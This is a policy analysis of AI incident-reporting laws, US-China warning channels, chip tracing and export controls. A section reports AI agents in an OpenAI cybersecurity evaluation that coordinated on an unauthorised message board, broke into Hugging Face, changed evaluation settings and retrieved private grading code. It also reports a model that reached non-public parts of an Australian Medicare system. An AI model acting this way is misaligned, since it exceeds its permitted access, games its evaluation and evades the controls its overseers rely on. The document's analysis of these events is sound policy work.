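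California, New York, the European Union and China all require some companies to report incidents, but they define an incident differently.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in the 24-hour case |
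| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office |
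| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Damage to networks, systems or data above set thresholds | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator |

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
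- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone was harmed. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. The exclusion makes sense, because companies constantly try to provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory and would otherwise overwhelm the regulator with reports. But near misses are often the most valuable incidents for a foreign government to hear about, because it still has time to protect itself.

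New York's legislature first passed a wider definition of a reportable incident than California's in 2025. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's wording, although New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline.

Most of the EU definition also depends on harm. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

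China's 2025 measures cover cyberattacks and network failures, whether or not AI is involved. The short deadlines apply to incidents classed as "relatively major" or worse, such as one that exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above five million yuan (about $700,000). A model that deceived its developers but caused no damage would not meet either threshold. China's rules for chatbots also contain a reporting duty, but it concerns illegal content.

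### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists the attack among the events that made calls for common safety standards more urgent.

The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), adds that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's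 research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

California's SB 53 was already in force. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so only the deception category could apply. The unauthorised message board and the interference with evaluation settings both suggest that the agents evaded OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one tested hacking skill. The state would also have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on a real company by hundreds of cooperating agents is good evidence of that, though a court might disagree.

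If the law did apply, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering the incident to report it. The report would have been confidential, since SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services could have sent it to the federal government but was not required to. The office's first annual summary is due in 2027 and will describe incidents only in anonymous and aggregated form. A foreign government relying on SB 53 would therefore have learned about the attack in 2026 only if the federal government had shared a report.

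**New York.** Under the RAISE Act, too, it would have been necessary to decide whether the event met the definition of a reportable incident. If it did, the Act would have required a report within 72 hours, and New York officials would have known up to 12 days earlier than their counterparts in California. The Act would not have helped other governments learn of the event.

**The European Union.** OpenAI sells its models in Europe and has signed the code of practice. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had to send a first report to Brussels within five days of learning that its models were involved. If the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released in Europe, it might have argued that the Act did not yet cover them.

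Europe sets a shorter deadline and also requires American companies that want to sell there to report directly to a foreign authority, the AI Office. No state agency has to forward the report, and Washington does not have to approve it. Chinese companies that offer their most capable models in Europe have the same duty. A country with a large enough market can therefore get some warnings by law that it would otherwise have to obtain by diplomacy. The United States and China cannot easily do this to each other, because each keeps out many of the other's AI services.

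**China.** If the company and the platform had both been Chinese, the platform would have had to report within four hours, but only if the damage passed the thresholds. The provincial regulator would then have told Beijing within an hour if the case was serious enough. The duty to report would have arisen from the damage to the platform's network, and the fact that hundreds of agents had organised themselves would have been incidental.

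Other governments could read about the attack in METR's report in August, soon enough to learn from it but too late to respond while it was happening. Chinese companies distribute many of their models through Hugging Face, so Beijing had a practical reason to want to know at once whether the agents had tampered with files there. A Chinese analyst who saw only the network traffic might also have taken hundreds of coordinated intrusions from an American company's computers for a state operation. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for giving notice, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

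Another case that summer directly involved a government. In June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a system that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. As an American ally, Australia is unlikely to have suspected an attack. If the system had belonged to China's health ministry, an early call from Washington would have been very useful, but none of the four laws would have required one.

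### How earlier lines performed

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 probably did more day to day than the hotline between Washington and Moscow. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and several had collided. Under the agreement, the navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. Serious incidents became less common, and the navies continued these annual reviews after relations worsened at the end of the 1970s.

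The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, although the crews understood each other well enough, because the Soviet government rejected the American claim to a right of passage there.

In 2013 the United States and Russia adapted a nuclear communication link for cyber incidents. Since the late 1980s, each had run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed day and night, to exchange notices of missile launches and other routine matters. Either government could now use these centres to ask about a cyber incident that seemed to come from the other's territory. A second line connected senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

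The first well-known use came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia over the nuclear centres' link not to interfere in the presidential election. Russia's reply was noncommittal. Its agents had stolen Democratic Party emails months before, so the message came too late to prevent the most damaging part of the operation. It may have discouraged an attack on the voting itself, but nobody outside the Russian government can be sure. The negotiators had designed the line to clear up misunderstandings, but Russia's interference was deliberate.

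In crises with China, the usual problem has been getting an answer. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan. American diplomats and officers spent hours trying to reach someone in authority.

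The American and Chinese defence ministries opened a direct telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023 China refused the American defence secretary's call about the Chinese balloon. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the "proper atmosphere" for talks. American officials wanted to use the line to calm a crisis, but the Chinese ministry treated talks as conditional on good American conduct.

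Chinese officials may also stay silent because they cannot speak before the leadership has settled its position, and better communications equipment would not solve that. A channel that officials can answer without a political decision is more promising. For example, technicians could exchange routine notices every week, so that they are already talking when something serious happens. The nuclear centres work this way, and so did the two navies. If the planned US-China memorandum on military crises connects only ministers, the Chinese side may well stay silent again in a crisis.

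### The case for the channel, and three objections

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that it is fairer to judge the channel as a confidence-building measure than as arms control. It would fail as arms control because it would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two, and it has no provision for verification or enforcement. But Lonergan thinks it could make each side's conduct more transparent and lower the risk that an accident escalates.

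The two governments share some of the relevant fears. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan also cites a Chinese position paper from 2021, which acknowledged that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism can begin without strategic trust and requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

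James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, also rejected arms control as a framework for now. At a discussion covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he cited the two countries' different views of the risks and the lack of data for such negotiations. The lack of data helps explain why reporting laws matter even to people who want a stricter agreement later, since a government without incident records has little to bring to a negotiation.

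One objection to the channel is that a warning reveals weakness. If Washington tells Beijing that an American model has broken out of its test environment, it discloses that the model can do this and that the company's safeguards failed. A warning about a software flaw could even help an attacker. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. American security specialists suspect that Chinese intelligence uses these reports, and they would hesitate to tell Beijing about more flaws.

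Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed at the same discussion that the governments begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents of concern, including some that are already public. A warning can describe an incident without explaining how the model works. In the Hugging Face case, it could have listed the files and accounts the agents touched and the times of the intrusions. This would protect most secrets, although the receiving government would still learn that the accident was possible. The sender has to weigh that disclosure against the chance that its rival discovers the intrusion anyway and assumes the worst.

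**A warning can also be false.** A government could attack a rival with AI agents and then report it as an accident. The rival can check some details, such as which computers the agents entered, against its own records, but those records will not show whether anyone ordered the attack.

The timing of the warning says more about this. Suppose that China detects an intrusion by American AI agents and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects Washington to report 80% of accidents sooner or later, and to pass off 40% of attacks as accidents. A message claiming an accident would then lower China's estimate that it was an attack from 50% to 33%:

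(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

Now suppose that the message arrives before China has noticed anything. An attacker would rarely spoil its own operation like this, perhaps 5% of the time. An honest government might manage to send such an early warning after 40% of accidents. China's estimate that it was an attack falls to 11%:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.11

The figures are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion. An early warning is more believable because an attacker who sent one would lose the advantage of surprise. A company that waits 15 days to report an incident delays the warning and makes it less convincing. A dated company report can also make the warning more believable, if Washington is willing to show it to Beijing, because the company wrote it for a domestic regulator and risks a fine if it lies.

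The remaining objection is that the other side may ignore the warning, and the history of US-China hotlines makes this a serious concern. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily achievable but that the question was whether the two countries would use it effectively. He also pointed out that the plan does not involve private companies, which would have to do much of the work after a warning arrived.

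A warning can be useful even if no minister ever replies. An engineer can act on a written notice that certain servers have been compromised as soon as they read it, whereas the American defence secretary's call in 2023 needed someone to pick up. The governments could make warnings more likely to be read and used by naming technical contacts, sending a test message every week and agreeing that acknowledging a notice does not mean accepting the sender's explanation. Each government would also need a quick way to pass foreign warnings to its own companies, because the reporting laws cover only information sent from companies to governments.

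## Rules on AI supply chains

The AI supply chain runs from minerals to finished products. A government can use supply-chain records to estimate what its companies are capable of building, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A government with good records of its own part of the chain can also give a rival figures about its AI industry that the rival can partly check.

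### From minerals to applications

Governments could make companies keep records at every stage of the chain, and some already do.

| Stage | What companies could record | An existing or proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | The mine, the refinery and each buyer | Since October 2024, China has required rare-earth companies to enter their product flows in a national tracing system |
| Chips | Each chip's serial number, owner and location | A US bill would require location checks on exported AI chips |
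| Data centres | Location, power use and number of chips | EU data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report their energy use every year, but not their chips |
| Cloud services | Who rents large amounts of computing power | The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers in 2024 |
| Models | The developer, the computing power that training took and the main sources of data | The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document these |
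| Applications | The models and software inside | In China, apps must show users the name and registration number of the generative model they use |

Records of chips reveal more about frontier AI than records of any other part of the AI supply chain. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. In large numbers, these chips also draw so much power that a government would struggle to hide them completely. A shipment of rare earths reveals little about AI because they also go into cars, phones and radar. Model files are harder to track than chips because anyone who has them can copy them in minutes.

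### Tracing chips

A chip register works much like a car register. The designer gives each chip a serial number and reports the first sale. Later owners report when they resell the chip, move it to another country or scrap it, and a government agency keeps the list. An owner could evade the register by selling a chip without reporting it, so some proposals also check where chips are.

One kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back over fibre within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer without extracting the key. The method is too coarse to tell one side of a land border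 from the other, and it can't locate an offline chip.

Representative Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a condition of exporting AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which could be a location check, a periodic on-site audit, or a regular statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user.

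A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. The details may differ from the June version. The House could vote within days, and chip tracking has a good chance of becoming law because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year.

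The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the leading AI chip designer Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia already sells a tool for monitoring chips across data centres that could indicate which country they are in. This supports Foster's account for cooperative customers, but it is unclear whether the tool would still work if a smuggler tampered with the chips.

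The other two options are easier to implement but also easier to cheat. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Rehman has no legal training and was commenting on the March text, but the June amendment also says "periodic". Rehman also notes that the deadline for the first checks has been extended from 180 days to a year, and that Commerce may keep the chip record but doesn't have to. The record could later help verify a treaty.

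The bill has a larger gap as a confidence-building measure because it exempts chips inside the United States. Washington would learn where American chips are in Malaysia or the Gulf, while Beijing would learn nothing about chips in Texas. China has already treated tracking as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Huizenga's amendment says the law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch (a way to disable the chip remotely). That may ease Chinese fears about chips being disabled, but not about being monitored.

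A government could share some of a chip register without exposing its companies' secrets. It could publish totals by region and a cryptographic fingerprint of the register, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single entry. If a rival later asked about a particular chip, the government could disclose that entry and prove that it was in the original register without revealing the rest. The fingerprint can prove that nobody has edited the register since the fingerprint was published, but not that the register was complete to begin with.

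### Identifying large cloud customers

A company in Shenzhen can train a model on chips in Malaysia by renting them over the internet. The chip register would show the correct owner and location but not the user. Rules on cloud customers are meant to fill this gap by having cloud providers check who their customers are before doing business with them, as banks do.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The companies would keep these details themselves, but would have to tell Commerce if a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting provisions in January 2025, and the department had not finalised the rule by the end of the year. The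 new defence bill would have Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would also force cloud companies to find out who is renting them.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ operations. China's cloud companies already verify the identities of customers who rent servers on the mainland. This lets the Chinese authorities, but not foreign governments, find out who is using domestic computing power.

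Rules on renting chips need not cover every customer. Under California's SB 53, a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training one in 90 days would require renting about 32,000 chips. A rule that covered only customers on that scale would affect very few companies.

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 3,200 chips through each of ten shell companies. Each shell would look like an ordinary large business. This would slow training, because chips that train one model must exchange data constantly and work best in the same building. Cloud companies could also look for customers who share an address or a bank account. Neither the slowdown nor these checks would help if the cloud company took part in the scheme.

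Governments could tell each other how many customers had passed the threshold in the past quarter and how many were foreign, without naming them. They could also agree to answer narrow questions, such as whether a given company had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations on their territory. Customers would have good reason to object. A Chinese company that rents American chips would not want its identity and training schedule in a US government file, and a European company might not either.

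### Declaring what is inside a product

A hospital's software might contain an open Chinese model that an American company has adapted, together with dozens of free software libraries. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in the model, the hospital may not know it is affected. A component declaration lists a product's parts and their versions, as a food label lists ingredients. For AI products, the list can also include the base model and the main training data.

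From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to keep a machine-readable list of each product's components. They must give the list to the authorities on request but need not publish it. The list need only cover "top-level" components, so it may omit a flawed component contained in another. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build products with them, and to publish a summary of the training data. China's rule that services must show the model's name makes the most important component public, though only for services that the public can use. The United States has no general rule, although federal agencies can ask their suppliers for component lists.

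Component names and versions are seldom highly sensitive, so governments could share far more about them than about chips or customers. Component lists would also help both sides respond faster to the shared flaws in open models that the *Qiushi* essay complained about, because an authority warned from abroad could find the affected products in hours.

Declarations are weakest against a company that lies. A developer can copy an open model, retrain it a little and rename it, so that the declaration lists an unfamiliar model instead of the original. Engineers can sometimes spot the copy by comparing the two models' internal numbers or outputs, but only if they have access to both. Detailed public lists also help attackers choose targets, which is a reason to give the full list to the authorities and publish only the name of the base model.

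### Checking a declared stock of chips

Suppose that Government B declares that its country has one million advanced AI chips, and Government A, its rival, checks the figure against three sets of records:

- **Sales.** A adds up what chip designers and server makers have sold to B's country. Resales and broken chips make the total uncertain.
- **Customs.** A adds up the imports that B's trading partners recorded. Traders sometimes describe servers vaguely or ship them onwards.
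- **Power.** A estimates how much electricity B's data centres use. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a million chips need 1,500 megawatts. Other computing in the same buildings blurs the estimate.

Each estimate has a typical error, the distance from the truth within which about two-thirds of such estimates fall. To limit false accusations, A challenges B only when an estimate exceeds B's declaration by at least 1.64 times the typical error. An honest B would then be falsely accused 5% of the time. The error rates below are invented.

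| Records | Typical error | Undeclared stock that A would miss half the time | Undeclared stock that A would detect 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50,000 chips | 82,000 | 164,000 |
| Customs | 100,000 | 164,000 | 329,000 |
| Power | 150,000 | 247,000 | 493,000 |
| All three together | 43,000 | 70,000 | 141,000 |

The last row gives more weight to the more accurate records:

1 ÷ √(1/50,000² + 1/100,000² + 1/150,000²) ≈ 1/43,000⁻¹ = 43,000

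It also assumes that the errors are independent and that undeclared chips show up in all three sets of records. But a government that wanted to hide chips would keep them out of the sales and customs records, for example by buying them through companies in a third country or making them at home. Those records would then match the declaration, and A would have only the power estimate, which misses a stock of 247,000 chips half the time. Those chips would need about 370 megawatts. Satellites would probably spot a single site of that size, but 75 sites of five megawatts each would look like ordinary data centres.

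A much smaller stock would be enough to worry A. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 145 days while drawing only 30 megawatts. Even if they left traces in all three sets of records, A would challenge B only 12% of the time, compared with 5% if B were hiding nothing. Checks on national totals can therefore rule out a second AI industry in B, but not a single secret frontier model.

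Inspections that use a chip register can do better at the sites B has declared. If B mixed the 20,000 undeclared chips in with the million declared ones, just under 2% of the chips on those sites would be missing from the register. Inspectors who checked 150 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

An unregistered chip is also harder to explain away than a high electricity bill. But the calculation fails if B learns which chips the inspectors will check, or keeps its undeclared chips at a site they don't know about.

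The United States would start with an advantage over China. Most of the world's leading chip designers are American, so Washington can ask them what they sold to China. Beijing has no similar power over the companies that supply American data centres. Washington will lose part of this advantage as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips.

### Rules that reassure and rules that exclude

Supply-chain rules affect a rival very differently depending on whether it could ever comply with them. A register of every large data centre in a country, whoever owns it, gives other governments information without singling anyone out. A ban on Chinese products shows Beijing only that China is excluded, and Chinese companies can do nothing to change that.

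Procurement bans on foreign AI are usually of the second kind. Australia barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and the American defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove the company's AI from its systems. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese authorities had likewise told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

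A government could instead require every supplier to declare its components, submit to security tests and keep data in the country. This would be fairer, but it would not remove the main worry about Chinese suppliers, which is that China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. No company can promise to ignore its own country's law, so it is reasonable to ban suppliers by country of origin from systems that hold military secrets. Both governments apply such bans to each other and are likely to expect them, so a narrow ban probably does little further damage to trust. The damage grows when governments extend the bans to ordinary businesses or press other countries to adopt them.

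The most prominent attempt to organise countries in this way is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the American think tank ITIF (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, available on the US State Department's website. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) explains that the declaration identifies two kinds of assets to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include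 goods, software, materials and know-how that could give hostile actors a military or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories pledge to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers and call for stronger enforcement of their national protections. They also propose five working groups, on subjects from supply-chain cooperation to security.

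The declaration's passages on economic coercion and "non-market" practices are almost certainly aimed at China, though it doesn't name the country. On 16 November the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026) ("Ten countries including the US sign the San Francisco Declaration"). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the group of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

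**One argument for exclusion is that it builds trust among allies.** Countries will share sensitive supply-chain records, such as customs data and customer lists, more readily with partners who protect them and don't intend to use them against the sender. The State Department has proposed a system of this sort, the Silicon Highway, to verify cargo cryptographically and speed up trusted shipments. It would begin in Panama with up to $50 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Better tracing could also bring partners more chips, since the original *Chip Security Act* (2025) says that detecting smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to them.

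Membership can also be a costly signal. Australia, Japan and South Korea all trade heavily with China and risk retaliation by siding with Washington. So far, though, they have not risked much. The November declaration leaves open how the signatories will carry out their commitments, so an ally would learn more from another member's customs records than from its signature. Critics call Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused, as Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, and they also ask why it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

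**The case that exclusion destroys trust with China** doesn't depend on what Pax Silica's members intend. The State Department calls Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that others see a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Jervis described this kind of security dilemma. When ten countries reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals, they become safer from Chinese pressure but also make it easier to cut China off. If Chinese officials expect exclusion whatever they do, they have less to gain from restraint and more reason to build a separate supply chain, which would leave fewer sales and customs records to check.

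The evidence from November suggests that the pact annoyed Beijing without ending cooperation. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen four days after the signing and still discussed guardrails for AI. That is a short time to judge by, and the working groups have not yet produced anything that would hurt Chinese companies. Beijing's reaction may be stronger if the groups agree on joint bans.

The United States could keep China out of the pact and still give it useful information. The simplest step would be to end the exemption for chips inside the United States and publish a yearly total of chips, with a cryptographic hash of the register behind it. American companies would object to the paperwork, and Chinese officials might see a very large total as a reason to build faster. The total would be more reassuring if the United States could also show what the chips were used for.

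## Export controls on chips and models

An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before certain goods, software or services go to foreign users. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also controlled access to two AI models. China controls exports of rare earths, and in October 2026 it proposed controls on AI models.

The United States and China aim most of these export controls at each other, so the controls are unlikely to build trust between them. When the American government refuses to sell China its best chips, Chinese officials can't tell whether it is being cautious or racing to build the most powerful AI, because it would refuse in either case. Export controls have a better chance of building trust among allies, between a supplier and its customers, or between rivals who both want to keep a technology away from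 third parties.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes a list of controlled items. An exporter starts by checking whether its product is on the list. For AI chips this depends mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 15,832, as Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates:

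989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200 can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but 8-bit numbers are half as long, so the score stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't change the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different number length.

The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the strictest rules for chips apply to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must also find out who will use the chips and for what, because a sale that would be legal if the buyer were a university may be illegal if the buyer is an army.

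If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application with other departments. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses the licence unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under "case-by-case review", it has no default answer.

American controls also cover goods made abroad. The "foreign direct product rule" puts a foreign-made item under American licensing if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. The rule can therefore cover the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which became important when the government began to control AI models.

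### One order for H200 chips

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed license applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China under a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow the sales if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review. The rule's examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, are the most advanced chips that a company in China may buy this way. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the limits.

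Suppose that a cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 H200s from an American exporter.

1. **Performance.** The H200's score of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second are both under the limits.
2. **Volume.** China may receive no more than half as much computing power from a given chip as American customers have received since its launch. If American customers have bought 200,000 H200s and China has already received 94,000, only 6,000 remain. The exporter has to cut the order.
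3. **American supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
4. **The buyer.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It submits the Shanghai company's procedures for screening customers, a description of its physical security, and a list of the remote users it expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
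5. **Trained models.** If the Shanghai company rents out the chips, it may not pass the weights of models trained on them to users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.
6. **The decision.** BIS and the other departments approve or refuse the application.
7. **Testing.** Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample that it has picked itself.

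Through this process, the US government learns a good deal about the Chinese company, including who rents its computers, while the Chinese government learns almost nothing about American companies. BIS also treats the buyer differently depending on where it puts the chips, and would presume denial if the Shanghai company wanted the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia.

### Renting chips in other countries

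Chinese companies could avoid licensing by renting chips abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Such renting became a large business. According to Morales's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, used the chips in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

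A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means a total score above 12 million:

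12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

Even if a B200 counted for no more than an H200, the 2,000 chips in Norway would exceed twice the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS adds together the chips in data centres that work as one unit, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting them between linked buildings. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying American companies in those countries.

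The threshold is low compared with what a frontier model needs. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 758 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of computation SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to combine many medium-sized rentals. But it also covers Chinese companies that only want to run a shopping assistant, and they will see it as a limit on China's economy.

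The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the Treasury, which also leads the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Neither the rule nor the San Francisco Declaration four days earlier stopped them from discussing AI guardrails.

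### Eighteen days of controls on AI models

The US government first applied an export control to released AI models in June 2026. The control covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was available to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos.

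| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary government reviews before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
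| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. Anthropic also said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

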